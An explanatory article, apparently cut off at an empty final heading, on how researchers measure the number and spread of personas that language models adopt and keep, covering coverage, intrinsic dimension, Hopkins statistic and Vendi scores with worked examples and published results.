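# Measuring how many personas a language model can adopt and keep

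## What does it mean for a language model to sustain many personas?

A language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Software then draws one token, appends it and repeats. Because the training text comes from many people, the same model can write as a nurse addressing a colleague, a ship's captain in a novel or a polite assistant. A persona is a person or character like these, with traits, views and a manner of speaking, that the model adopts at a user's request or without being asked. Persona range is the number and spread of distinguishable personas that one version of a model adopts and keeps.

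Researchers want to know this range for two reasons. Some use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents or for the future users of a product, and a thousand simulated respondents are of little use if they all answer alike. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Chameleon's Limit* that such work assumes a model given a detailed profile can simulate an individual whose behaviour reflects all the attributes together. Other researchers study training, and ask whether turning a text predictor into an assistant leaves the many characters available or replaces them with one.

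### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Everything they do afterwards to make it a usable assistant is called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a book-length introduction to post-training. Lambert's course slides include an example from a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Given the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush and then goes on to name the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. It continues the text as a document because it has not been trained to treat the opening as a question that needs one answer.

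Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on example instructions paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often follows, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) divides it into three stages. First, people compare answers and mark which they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, then learns from thousands of these comparisons to predict human preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. Many also add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

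A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at some point in this sequence. The most important comparison here is between a base checkpoint and the post-trained checkpoint that developers made from it, because the two share their original training text and differ in what came after. Outside researchers can compare them only if the developer has published both, so most of the evidence on persona range comes from open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 4 to 70 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the largest commercial systems.

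### A base model as a mixture over speakers

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses a toy example to explain why a text predictor would contain characters. In the example, three equally common types of author write an encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one list of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything on both lists, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author and is unsigned. A model that predicts this encyclopedia well has to work out from an article's opening sentences which type of author is probably writing.

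For example, suppose each list holds ten statements, with no overlap, and an author writes by picking at random from the statements he believes. Before the first sentence, the chance that it comes from list B is 1/2. Suppose the article then opens with a statement from list A. A B-type author could not have written it. An A-type author picks that statement one time in ten and an O-type author one time in twenty, so the writer is A-type with probability 2/3 and O-type with probability 1/3. Of these two, only the O-type author picks from list B, and he does so half the time, so the chance that the next statement comes from list B is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. After a second statement from list A, the odds are four to one that the author is A-type, and the chance of a list-B statement next falls to 1/10.

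Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the same reasoning for human dialogue as

p(u|c) = ∫ p(u|c,z) p(z|c) dz

Here u is the next utterance, c is the context (all the text so far) and z is the state of the speaker, including emotions, beliefs and goals. p(z|c) is the probability of each kind of speaker given the context, and p(u|c,z) is the probability that such a speaker would produce u in that context. The integral averages p(u|c,z) over all possible speakers, weighting each by p(z|c). In the encyclopedia, z has only three values, so the integral becomes a sum of three terms. The formula also describes a way to generate text by drawing a speaker who fits the context, then drawing something that speaker would say.

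Strictly, the equation describes human text. A base model approximates it to the extent that its training converged and its corpus represents the people in question. The formula doesn't require the network to contain a list of speakers. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a model's role-play to a game of twenty questions in which the model answers without having chosen an object. Each answer is consistent with the earlier ones, and if the player regenerates the final reveal, the model may name a different object that fits the answers equally well. A character in a dialogue is undetermined in the same way, and each further line rules out some candidates.

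Counting personas is difficult because one description can fit many people. "A 45-year-old nurse from Leeds" describes thousands. Kang and colleagues argue that if the model is a keen gardener in one run and detests gardening in the next, it has made no error, because the experimenter has drawn two people from the group that fits the description. A persona in an experiment is therefore a mixture of possible people, narrowed by the description. A long life story leaves far fewer candidates than a line of demographics.

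Researchers agree less about what post-training does to the mixture. Kang and colleagues hold that it makes the personality part of z largely independent of c, so the model answers in much the same voice whatever the context. (The discussion of lost output diversity returns to their comparison of base and instruction-tuned models.) *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn to simulate many characters in the first stage of training and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, though Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. On this account, the other characters may well survive post-training, unused until a prompt calls for them. If Kang and colleagues are right, it should be hard to elicit those characters with a prompt.

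Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, draw a related distinction for models that behave badly in general after narrow training on harmful data. Such training may shift the default character and leave the repertoire intact, degrade the repertoire, or do both. The same possibilities apply to ordinary post-training. If a checkpoint's default answers all sound alike, any of these could have happened, and we cannot tell which from the default answers alone.

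### Three quantities under one name

"Persona diversity" can refer to variety in the written descriptions of personas. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) measures this by turning each persona in a set of five into numbers and computing, among other things, the smallest distance between any two. It treats how the personas relate to the responses as a separate question. This separation is sensible because the variety in the descriptions comes from whoever wrote them, and a model could still give the same reply to every one.

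The phrase can also refer to variety in what the model produces when it receives those descriptions. Persona range concerns this quantity.

Finally, it can refer to variety when nobody assigns a persona, which a researcher can measure by asking a checkpoint the same question a hundred times and seeing how much the answers differ. In the formula, this variety combines the range of speakers possible in a neutral context with the range of things each speaker might say. It can shrink because the model now defaults to one speaker, even if a description in the prompt would still produce another. Much of the argument over post-training and diversity is about whether findings on unprompted variety also apply to prompted personas.

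### Variation within a persona and between personas

Even with personas assigned, variety has two sources. Within-persona diversity is variation among repeated samples from the same persona, and between-persona diversity is variation that comes from changing the persona. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) defines measures of both for questionnaire ratings. Within-persona diversity is the standard deviation of one persona's repeated ratings on a question, averaged over all personas and questions, and robustness is the inverse of this average. Between-persona diversity, which the paper calls susceptibility, is the standard deviation of the personas' mean ratings on a question, averaged over all questions.

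Suppose two personas, a retired sergeant and a street musician, each rate the importance of respect for authority three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The table shows three patterns of ratings that a checkpoint might produce.

| Pattern | Sergeant | Musician | Within-persona spread | Between-persona spread | Variance of all six ratings | Share due to persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct, varied | 4, 5, 3 | 1, 2, 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.92 | 77% |
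| Blurred | 5, 0, 3 | 4, 1, 2 | 2.0 | 0.17 | 2.92 | 1% |
| Distinct, fixed | 4, 4, 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 100% |

In the distinct, varied pattern, the sergeant averages 4 and the musician 1. Each mean is 1.5 from the midpoint of 2.5, and this distance is the between-persona spread. The blurred pattern contains the same six ratings, assigned differently, so the variety of the pooled answers is unchanged even though the personas have almost disappeared. The distinct, fixed pattern has less variety, with only two different answers among the six, but the sergeant and the musician are as far apart as before. Total output diversity therefore doesn't show whether a model has kept its personas distinct.

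The last column is based on the variance of all the ratings, which equals the average variance within each persona plus the variance of the persona means (each variance here is calculated by dividing by the number of ratings). For the distinct, varied pattern, the total is 0.67 + 2.25 = 2.92, and the variance of the persona means is 77% of that. Xiao and colleagues apply a measure of this type, the intra-class correlation, to the wording of self-introductions.

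Whether within-persona diversity is good depends on the task. On a questionnaire it looks like instability, since a person with settled views should give roughly the same rating twice. In storytelling it is desirable, because one narrator can tell more than one story. The amount of diversity also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often sampling departs from the most probable token. As temperature approaches zero, repeated answers become identical and within-persona diversity disappears for any model, so a comparison between checkpoints means little unless both are sampled at the same temperature.

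### Adopting a persona and keeping it

A model adopts a persona if its answers fit the description and differ from those it gives under other personas. It keeps the persona if this remains true after many exchanges, or in a new conversation with the same description. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) test these two kinds of stability separately. To test stability between conversations, they start about fifty independent runs under each condition and measure how much the scores vary. To test stability within a conversation, they have the model talk with a neutral partner for 18 turns and measure the persona after turns 6, 12 and 18. Each time, the model fills in a questionnaire about itself and other models rate the text it has written, because its questionnaire answers might still fit the persona after its writing no longer does.

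Simulations of groups depend on the model keeping its personas, because trust and negotiation build up over many exchanges. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues note that if the simulated people drift, a pattern that emerges among them may be an artefact of the drift. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "persona drift", but for a model that slips out of its default Assistant character during a conversation. A pirate who gradually turns back into an assistant and an assistant who gradually turns into a mystic have both failed to keep a persona, but only the pirate's drift makes a varied set of personas more alike.

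### From answers to a count

Most studies of persona range follow the same four steps: choose personas, elicit answers, turn the answers into numbers, and score the whole set.

Researchers either take persona descriptions from an existing collection or build them from attributes. Xiao and colleagues sampled 2,000 combinations from 26 attributes, including age, country, political ideology and hobbies, and kept 1,144 after removing incomplete or inconsistent ones. The number of descriptions limits the result, since a study that uses 100 descriptions cannot find more than 100 assigned personas.

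Researchers describe a person in the prompt, instruct the model to play that person, and then ask a question. Costa and colleagues asked each of 100 personas the 30 questions of a standard moral questionnaire ten times, for a total of 30,000 requests per model. They asked one question at a time so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

Ratings are already numbers, so the answers of 1,144 personas to a 44-item personality questionnaire give 1,144 points in a space of 44 dimensions. Free text needs an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text (or a set of answers) so that similar items lie close together. A separate, usually small, neural network computes the embedding. Xiao and colleagues asked each persona to introduce itself three times, embedded the three texts and averaged them into one point per persona. The choice of embedding partly determines what counts as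 a different persona. For example, an embedding that responds mainly to subject matter will place two personas far apart if they talk about different hobbies, even in the same voice.

Xiao and colleagues distinguish persona fidelity, which is how closely one persona's behaviour matches its assigned traits, from the diversity of the population. Researchers can check fidelity one persona at a time, but high fidelity doesn't guarantee a diverse population. Suppose every persona labelled "extravert" picks the highest option on every question about sociability, and every persona labelled "introvert" picks the lowest. Each persona matches its label perfectly, but the whole population produces only two distinct sets of answers to those questions.

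## How much of the human range do prompted personas cover?

A thousand simulated people can differ from one another and still leave out many kinds of real person. To find out how many, researchers need real people's answers to the same questions. Xiao and colleagues compare eight post-trained models with a human sample and conclude that all eight show what they call persona collapse, in which personas with different descriptions give more similar answers than their descriptions warrant.

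### From a questionnaire to points in space

The main test is the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire of 44 statements such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative". Respondents rate each statement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), and the ratings add up to scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A model rates every statement as each of 1,144 personas. The ratings form a matrix with one row per persona and one column per statement. Here is a small invented one, with three statements instead of 44:

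| Persona | Talkative | Reserved | Worries a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired sergeant | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Street musician | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Night-shift nurse | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Each row is a point, and the distance between two rows is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values. The sergeant and the musician differ by 3, 3 and 2, so they are √22 ≈ 4.7 apart. The nurse is 3.0 from the musician and 3.3 from the sergeant.

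The prompt lists a persona's 26 attributes and tells the model to answer entirely from that person's perspective. The attributes include levels of the Big Five traits, so the model may be told that the persona is highly extraverted and then asked to rate how talkative the persona is.

The human ratings come from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025), which surveyed a representative sample of 2,058 people in the United States. They spent an average of 2.42 hours answering 500 questions over four waves.

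### Coverage

Coverage is the share of human respondents who have at least one simulated persona nearby. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, devised the score for image generators, and its formula is

coverage = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[some persona lies within rₖ(i) of human i]

N is the number of humans, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The radius rₖ(i) is the distance from human i to the k-th nearest other human, so "nearby" means about as close as that person's nearest neighbors. The radius is larger where people are sparse. Xiao and colleagues use k = 5.

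Suppose five humans stand on a line at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. With k = 1, everyone's radius is 1. A model produces three personas at 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1. The humans at 2, 3 and 4 are at most 0.9 from the nearest persona, so they count as covered. Those at 1 and 5 are 1.9 away and don't count. Coverage is 3/5 = 0.6, although the personas span only a twentieth of the human range.

Coverage depends a good deal on k. With k = 2, the humans at 1 and 5 have a radius of 2, because their second-nearest neighbour is two steps away. The same three personas then cover everyone.

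An older score, recall, puts the spheres around the generated items instead of the real ones. A generated outlier is far from its neighbours, so it gets a large sphere that may contain many real items. When Naeem and colleagues added such outliers to two sets of generated images, recall rose by more than 11% and 15%, and coverage by less than 2%. They also took data with ten clusters and gradually shifted the generated points towards one of them. Recall hardly changed until that cluster held 90% of the points, whereas coverage fell steadily. This test resembles a model that drifts towards one kind of person while still producing a few of the others.

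A perfect simulator wouldn't score 1.00 in the study by Xiao and colleagues. Suppose the model drew its 1,144 personas from exactly the same distribution as the 2,058 humans. A given human would be uncovered only if the five nearest points, out of all the other humans and all the personas, were human. Each is human with probability of about 0.64, so this happens about 0.64⁵ ≈ 0.11 of the time. Naeem and colleagues give the exact expression for M personas:

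expected coverage = 1 − [(N−1)…(N−k)] / [(M+N−1)…(M+N−k)]

For these sample sizes it gives 0.89, which is a fairer ceiling than the 1.00 that the humans receive when scored against themselves. The ceiling is 0.21 for 100 personas and 0.66 for 500, so coverage scores from studies with different numbers of personas aren't comparable. (Some studies of persona generation measure coverage of a space of possible answers, with no human reference at all.)

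A low score could therefore mean that a study used too few personas. Xiao and colleagues tested this by adding personas step by step, and found that coverage levels off. A perfect simulator's coverage would keep climbing towards 1, so a plateau well below 1 suggests that some kinds of people resemble none of the personas, however many the researchers add.

### How a thin population can score well

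Suppose nine humans answer two questions on a scale from 1 to 3, one human for each combination of answers, and k is 4. The four humans at the corners have a radius of 2, the four in the middle of a side have a radius of √2, and the one in the centre has a radius of 1. A model produces only three personas, with answers (1, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 2). Three humans match a persona exactly, and the other six are 1 away from one and have a radius of at least √2. Every human therefore has a persona within their radius, so coverage is 1.0 even though the personas all give the same answer to the second question.

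Xiao and colleagues describe the same problem in 44 dimensions, with 2,000 points evenly spaced along a single line. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) reports a related weakness. In one simulation, coverage stayed at 1 while the generated points became steadily more diverse, then dropped to 0 once the points lay outside the spheres. Xiao and colleagues therefore add three measures that need no human reference.

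**Local intrinsic dimension** estimates in how many independent directions the points around a given point vary. If r₁ to rₖ are the distances to its k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

dimension = −1 / [(1/k) × Σᵢ log(rᵢ/rₖ)]

The thin population fails this test, which estimates dimension from the distances between a point and its nearest neighbours. On a line, neighbours lie at all distances. Five neighbours at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give an estimated dimension of 1.5, and the estimate approaches 1 as the number of neighbours grows. In a space of many dimensions, a sphere has far more room near its surface than near its centre, so neighbours tend to lie at similar distances. Five neighbours at 4.0, 4.3, 4.6, 4.8 and 5.0 give an estimated dimension of about 10.

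A high dimension isn't always good, because random answers vary in every direction. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that models predict individual respondents' answers to the Twin-2K-500 survey with an accuracy of about 0.72, or 0.88 when divided by the rate at which respondents repeat their own answers on a retest. These figures imply a repeat rate of about 0.82, so part of the human dimension is probably noise that a simulator doesn't need to copy.

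**The Hopkins statistic** detects clumps. One drops random probes into the space and measures the distance u from each probe to the nearest persona, then picks personas at random and measures the distance w from each to its nearest neighbour. The version that Xiao and colleagues use is

H = Σu / (Σu + Σw)

If the personas are scattered at random, both distances are similar and H is about 0.5. If they form tight clumps, w is small, many probes land in gaps, and H approaches 1. Even spacing, as in a lattice, pushes H towards 0. *Will the Real Hopkins Statistic Please Stand Up?* (Wright, 2022) gives an example with redwood seedlings. Three probes are 0.085, 0.078 and 0.158 from the nearest seedling, while three seedlings are 0.028, 0.028 and 0.12 from their nearest neighbours. The formula gives 0.321/0.497 = 0.65, which suggests clumping.

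Wright squares these distances because the seedlings grow in two dimensions, and gets 0.71. He argues that the exponent should equal the number of dimensions, because H then follows a known distribution, which we can use to calculate how far it may stray from 0.5 by chance. For 44 questions the exponent would be 44. If the probe distances were just 10% longer than the others, H would then be 0.985, compared with 0.52 without the exponent. Leaving out the exponent gives more readable numbers but no such test of significance.

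The shape of the space also affects H. When Wright scattered points at random in a square, the median H was 0.51. When he kept only the points inside a circle but still placed probes across the whole square, the median rose to 0.75, even though the points had no clumps. Personality ratings never fill the whole space of possible answers, since few people are both very talkative and very reserved. It is therefore better to compare a model's H with the human value than with 0.5.

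**The inverse Simpson index** measures the diversity of answers to one question at a time. If pₗ is the share of personas that choose option l, the index is 1/Σpₗ². This is an effective number, meaning the number of equally popular options that would be as diverse as the observed answers. Five equally popular options give 5, and an even split between answers 1 and 5 gives 2. If 84% of personas choose the midpoint and the rest divide evenly between 1 and 5, the index is only 1.4. A high value could come from personas that choose at random, because the formula ignores which persona gave which answer.

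### Results on the personality questionnaire

The eight models are open-weight or specialised systems. Four are general assistants: Llama-3.1-8B from Meta and three Qwen3 models from Alibaba. CoSER-Llama-8B and CoSER-Qwen-32B had extra supervised fine-tuning on literary characters. HER-32B adds reinforcement learning for role-play, and MiniMax-M2-Her is a role-play model from the Chinese company MiniMax. The last two columns, fidelity and d, are discussed below.

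| Respondents | Coverage | Local dimension | Hopkins | Effective options (of 5) | Fidelity | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.00 | 14.4 | 0.57 | 3.69 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.71 | 2.98 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 0.70 | 3.23 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 4.6 | 0.72 | 2.35 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 0.69 | 3.36 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 5.8 | 0.68 | 3.02 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
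| HER-32B | 0.38 | 6.9 | 0.65 | 2.52 | 0.92 | 6.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 0.91 | 1.36 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 0.50 | 4.49 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

An earlier version of the paper, which included ten models, reports a coverage of 0.49 for HER-32B. The other figures in the HER-32B row are from that version.

Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, has the highest coverage at 0.80, not far below the 0.89 expected of a perfect simulator. But its local dimension is 7.3, compared with 14.4 for humans, so its personas reach most regions of the human range but vary in only about half as many directions. Every model except MiniMax-M2-Her has a local dimension between 4.6 and 7.3, which is close to the number of traits in the questionnaire, five. We would expect this if the models derived all 44 answers from the five trait levels in the description, but Xiao and colleagues don't test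 this explanation.

CoSER-Llama-8B fails more obviously: it gives the midpoint 83.7% of the time and almost never uses options 2 and 4. Its personas form a few dense clumps in the middle of the human distribution and cover 16% of the people.

### Fidelity and caricature

Xiao and colleagues measure persona fidelity with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the personas' trait scores fall in the order that their descriptions call for. They then compare the personas described as high in a trait with those described as low, using Cohen's d:

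d = (mean of the high group − mean of the low group) / standard deviation within the groups

If the high group averages 4.6, the low group averages 1.4 and the standard deviation within each is 0.4, d is 8. All five models with a fidelity above 0.9 have a d above 6. Xiao and colleagues cite d = 2, which counts as very large in research on human personality. Two bell curves share about 32% of their area when d = 2 and about 0.3% when d = 6. The extraverts that such a model plays are all more extraverted than nearly all its introverts, and hardly any personas fall in between.

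The threshold of 2 may be too strict, because the descriptions sort the personas by the same trait the questionnaire measures. For a trait that follows a bell curve in humans, comparing the top third of people with the bottom third would give a d of about 4.1 from the sorting alone. The models' values of 6.7 to 13.7 are still well above that.

Rank correlation does not penalize caricature. A model can most reliably place every extravert above every introvert by moving the two groups to opposite ends of the scale, and it gets a high fidelity score for doing so.

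However, the claim in the earlier version's abstract that the most faithful models produce the most stereotyped populations holds for d but not for coverage. Qwen3-32B has the highest fidelity of the eight models and the second-highest coverage, and the two models with the lowest coverage also have the lowest fidelity. Eight models, several of them related, are too few to establish a general trade-off between playing each persona well and covering the human range.

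### Varied but outside the human range

MiniMax-M2-Her covers 6% of the humans, and its personas vary in ways that people do not. If we ignored the human sample, it would look like the best simulator, because it uses the five options almost equally, its personas show no clumping, and its local dimension exceeds the human one.

Random answers would produce much of this pattern. Someone answering at random would use every option and vary in all 44 directions, but would also claim to be both talkative and reserved, so their answers would be far from any real person's. The model's fidelity is 0.41 rather than 0, so its answers aren't wholly random. Still, its high- and low-trait groups are only 1.1 standard deviations apart, and much of its variation seems to have little to do with the persona.

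The free-text task supports this reading. Xiao and colleagues sampled each persona's three self-introductions at a temperature of 0.9 and measured seven features of the texts, including length, variety of vocabulary, hedging and emotional words. For each feature they computed the intra-class correlation (ICC), the share of variation that comes from differences between personas:

ICC = (MS_between − MS_within) / (MS_between + (k − 1) × MS_within)

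Here k is the number of samples per persona, MS_within is the average variance among one persona's samples, and MS_between is k times the variance of the persona means. The sergeant rated respect for authority 4, 5 and 3, and the musician rated it 1, 2 and 0, so MS_within is 1 and MS_between is 13.5. The ICC is 12.5/15.5 = 0.81.

MiniMax-M2-Her has the lowest average ICC of the eight models, at 0.17, so 83% of the variation is between attempts by the same persona. Qwen3-4B has the highest, at 0.51, but its introductions follow a template, and 13.6% of them begin with the same sentence once names and numbers are removed. A model can have a high ICC and still write dull introductions, because ICC measures the share of the variation that comes from the persona, not the total amount of variation.

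Self-introductions also show which of a persona's attributes models state. Averaged over the eight models, 89% of the texts state the persona's gender and 86% the country, but only 57% state the political outlook, 30% the age and 23% the social class. Xiao and colleagues counted keywords, some of them loose. For example, any text with the word "they" counts as stating that a persona is non-binary, and "school" counts towards being a child. They also caution that a low rate shows only that the texts rarely state an attribute, since a model may convey class through a job or a neighbourhood. They have no human introductions for comparison, and real people seldom mention their social class to someone they have just met.

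### Reversals between tasks

In a third task, the model reads 131 moral dilemmas, each with a narrator in conflict with other people, and rates who is in the wrong on a five-point scale. The models rank differently on this task, so a ranking by persona range on one task may be wrong for another. CoSER-Llama-8B, which barely moved from the midpoint on the personality questionnaire, uses 4.27 effective options out of 5, the most of any model. Qwen3-4B, which had the best coverage of human personalities, uses 1.20, and all 1,144 of its personas give the same rating on 17 of the dilemmas.

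It is harder to tell which model does better on the dilemmas, because no human sample has rated them. In the prompt, the persona description is also followed by a request for an "impartial, third-person observer", so a model that gives nearly the same verdict under every persona may be following that instruction.

The wide spread of CoSER-Llama-8B doesn't show that its personas hold different moral views either. Xiao and colleagues calculate that a persona's political outlook explains between 0.2% and 0.5% of the variation in ratings, depending on which of the eight models is tested. If the 1,144 personas were divided into four political groups that had no effect on ratings, we would still expect the groups to explain about 3/1,143, or 0.26%, by chance. Gender, country and social class add similarly little. These results only weakly support the conclusion in the earlier version's abstract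 that the personas' behaviour tracks coarse demographic stereotypes. The rest of the variation must come from other attributes or from noise. One rating per persona and dilemma isn't enough to separate the two, but repeated ratings would be, as the repeated introductions were.

### Fine-tuning for role-play

In two comparisons on the personality questionnaire, models fine-tuned on literary characters cover less of the human range than models without that training. Llama-3.1-8B has a coverage of 0.47, while CoSER-Llama-8B, a fine-tuned model with the same architecture, has 0.16. Its fidelity is also lower, at 0.80 against 0.92. In the larger Qwen family, coverage falls from 0.64 in Qwen3-32B to 0.56 after the same kind of fine-tuning, and to 0.38 in HER-32B, which adds reinforcement learning.

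These drops are larger than the variation between runs of one model. Xiao and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B with and without step-by-step reasoning and got coverages of 0.66 and 0.63, compared with 0.64 in the default setting. The small difference also suggests that reasoning before each answer does little to widen the range of personas.

Although coverage falls across the Qwen sequence, d also falls, from 13.7 to 9.6 to 6.7, so the personas become less exaggerated, with almost no change in fidelity. Local dimension goes from 5.1 to 4.6 and then up to 6.9. HER-32B's personas are less caricatured than Qwen3-32B's and vary along somewhat more dimensions, but they cover a smaller part of the human range. The earlier version of the paper, which also tested the general-purpose MiniMax-M2, shows a similar but more drastic change. MiniMax-M2 had a coverage of 0.55, a dimension of 6.5 and a fidelity of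 0.95, against 0.06, 22.3 and 0.41 for MiniMax-M2-Her. Xiao and colleagues attribute the change to reinforcement learning, but a comparison of two released models can't isolate the effect of one training step.

The training data may explain part of the loss. Characters in novels aren't a sample of the American public, so a model that learned to play them well could answer less like ordinary survey respondents. It could also get worse at questionnaires in general. CoSER-Llama-8B used a wide range of the scale on the moral dilemmas, which shows that the fine-tuning didn't make all its answers uniform.

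### The choice of reference and models

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their human reference comes only from the United States. The personas also come from India, Brazil, China, France and Nigeria, and some are children. A model that simulated all of them perfectly might produce answers that no American respondent gave, and might miss some that Americans often give. Its coverage would then be below the ceiling of 0.89 even without any collapse. This affects all eight models equally, so it weakens the absolute scores more than the comparisons between models.

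The study also leaves out the strongest proprietary models. The nearest evidence is from the earlier version, where Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, had a coverage of 0.71, a dimension of 5.4 and a d of 13.7. These figures are similar to Qwen3-32B's, so they give no reason to think commercial training solves the problem, but one small model is weak evidence about much larger and newer ones.

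The lack of base models most limits what the study can show about the effect of post-training. In the earlier version, Xiao and colleagues write that persona collapse follows directly from RLHF, which draws a model towards a single helpful assistant. None of their experiments can confirm this. Even Qwen3-32B, which they label "base" in the fine-tuning comparison, is a post-trained assistant, so the comparisons show the effect of training an assistant further, not of turning a text predictor into one. A base model might cover more of the human range, or it might follow the descriptions so loosely that its answers resembled those of MiniMax-M2-Her. Xiao and colleagues leave base models to future work.

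## What does a Vendi score say about a set of personas?

Coverage requires human answers to the same questions, which Xiao and colleagues lacked for the moral dilemmas and the self-introductions. A Vendi score requires only the model's own answers and a rule for how similar any two of them are. Friedman and Dieng proposed it in *The Vendi Score* (2023) as a general measure of diversity for machine learning. Like the inverse Simpson index, it is an effective number, but it also accounts for how similar the items are. A single persona that told 40 unrelated stories could get a Vendi score of 40, so that score does not necessarily mean the model adopted 40 personas.

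### From similarities to an effective number

Effective numbers come from ecology. Suppose a wood has ten species of tree, but 91% of the trees are oaks and each of the other species makes up 1%. A count of species gives 10, the same as for a wood in which all ten are equally common. Ecologists therefore calculate an effective number from the share p of each species:

effective number = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

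The part in brackets is the Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain we would be about the species of a tree picked at random. Ten equally common species have an entropy of log 10, so their effective number is 10. The oak wood has an effective number of 1.6. A wood with twice as many equally common species has twice the effective number, so ratios between effective numbers are meaningful.

Texts don't come sorted into species, and two texts can be partly alike. Friedman and Dieng get around this by calculating the shares from similarities. The researcher first chooses a similarity function, or kernel, that gives 1 for identical texts and 0 for wholly different ones. The cosine similarity between two embeddings (the cosine of the angle between them) is a common choice. The similarities between all n texts fill a table K with n rows and n columns. The next step is to divide K by n and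 calculate its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of the species shares:

Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Each text can be represented as an arrow of length 1, with a small angle between similar texts. The largest eigenvalue is the share of the arrows' total squared length that lies along the direction they most have in common. The second is the largest share along any direction at right angles to the first, and so on. The score for n texts ranges from 1, when they are all identical and one direction has the whole share, to n, when they are all completely different and each has its own direction with a share of 1/n.

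For example, suppose the retired sergeant introduces himself twice, the street musician introduces himself once, and a kernel gives these similarities:

| | Sergeant, first | Sergeant, second | Musician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergeant, first | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Sergeant, second | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Musician | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The eigenvalues of K are 1.8, 0.2 and 1, and dividing by 3 gives 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33. The 0.60 reflects what the sergeant's two texts share, the 0.07 reflects how they differ, and the 0.33 comes from the musician. The entropy is 0.85 and the Vendi score is 2.35. The score would be 1.89 if the sergeant's two texts were identical, and 3 if they had nothing in common.

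The average dissimilarity over all pairs is a simpler measure, but it can miss repetition. Friedman and Dieng compared 2,500 molecules from each of eight generators. A hidden Markov model had the third-highest average dissimilarity (0.871) but by far the lowest Vendi score, 251, while the others scored between 475 and 537. It had produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules, and the clusters were far enough apart to keep the average high. A model that repeats a few stock characters could also have a high average dissimilarity if those characters differ enough from one another.

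### Rare voices and the order of the score

Shannon entropy is one of several ways to turn shares into an effective number. Ecologists use a whole family of them, the Hill numbers, which differ in their order q:

Hill number of order q = (Σᵢ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

Order 0 counts every species equally, however rare. As q approaches 1, the formula approaches the exponential of the Shannon entropy, and order 2 gives the inverse Simpson index. At infinite order, only the most common species matters, and the Hill number is 1 divided by its share. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, replace the shares with eigenvalues, which gives a Vendi score for every order. They prove that if items of the same type are identical and items of different types are completely different, the nonzero eigenvalues equal the shares of the types, so the Vendi scores equal the Hill numbers.

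Suppose a checkpoint gives 100 answers, of which 90 are in an assistant's voice, five in a pirate's and five in a mystic's. If the answers in each voice are identical, the eigenvalues are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05.

| Order | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score | 3 | 2.73 | 1.48 | 1.23 | 1.11 |

The score always falls or stays level as the order rises. A low order is better for checking whether the pirate and the mystic exist at all, and a high order is better for judging what a user will typically meet. Most published scores use order 1, which weights each type by its share.

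But real answers in one voice are never identical, and low orders are also sensitive to the small differences between them. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (Nielsen, Pasarkar and colleagues, 2025) shows both effects in genetic sequences of the COVID-19 virus from the United Kingdom. At high orders, diversity rises sharply when two distinct variants circulate together. At order 0.1, these peaks disappear, and the score drops when a new variant, whose members are still nearly identical, takes over. If personas behave like variants, a high-order score will mainly reflect a few large, well-separated voices, and a low-order score will mainly reflect the variety within each voice.

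### The effect of sample size

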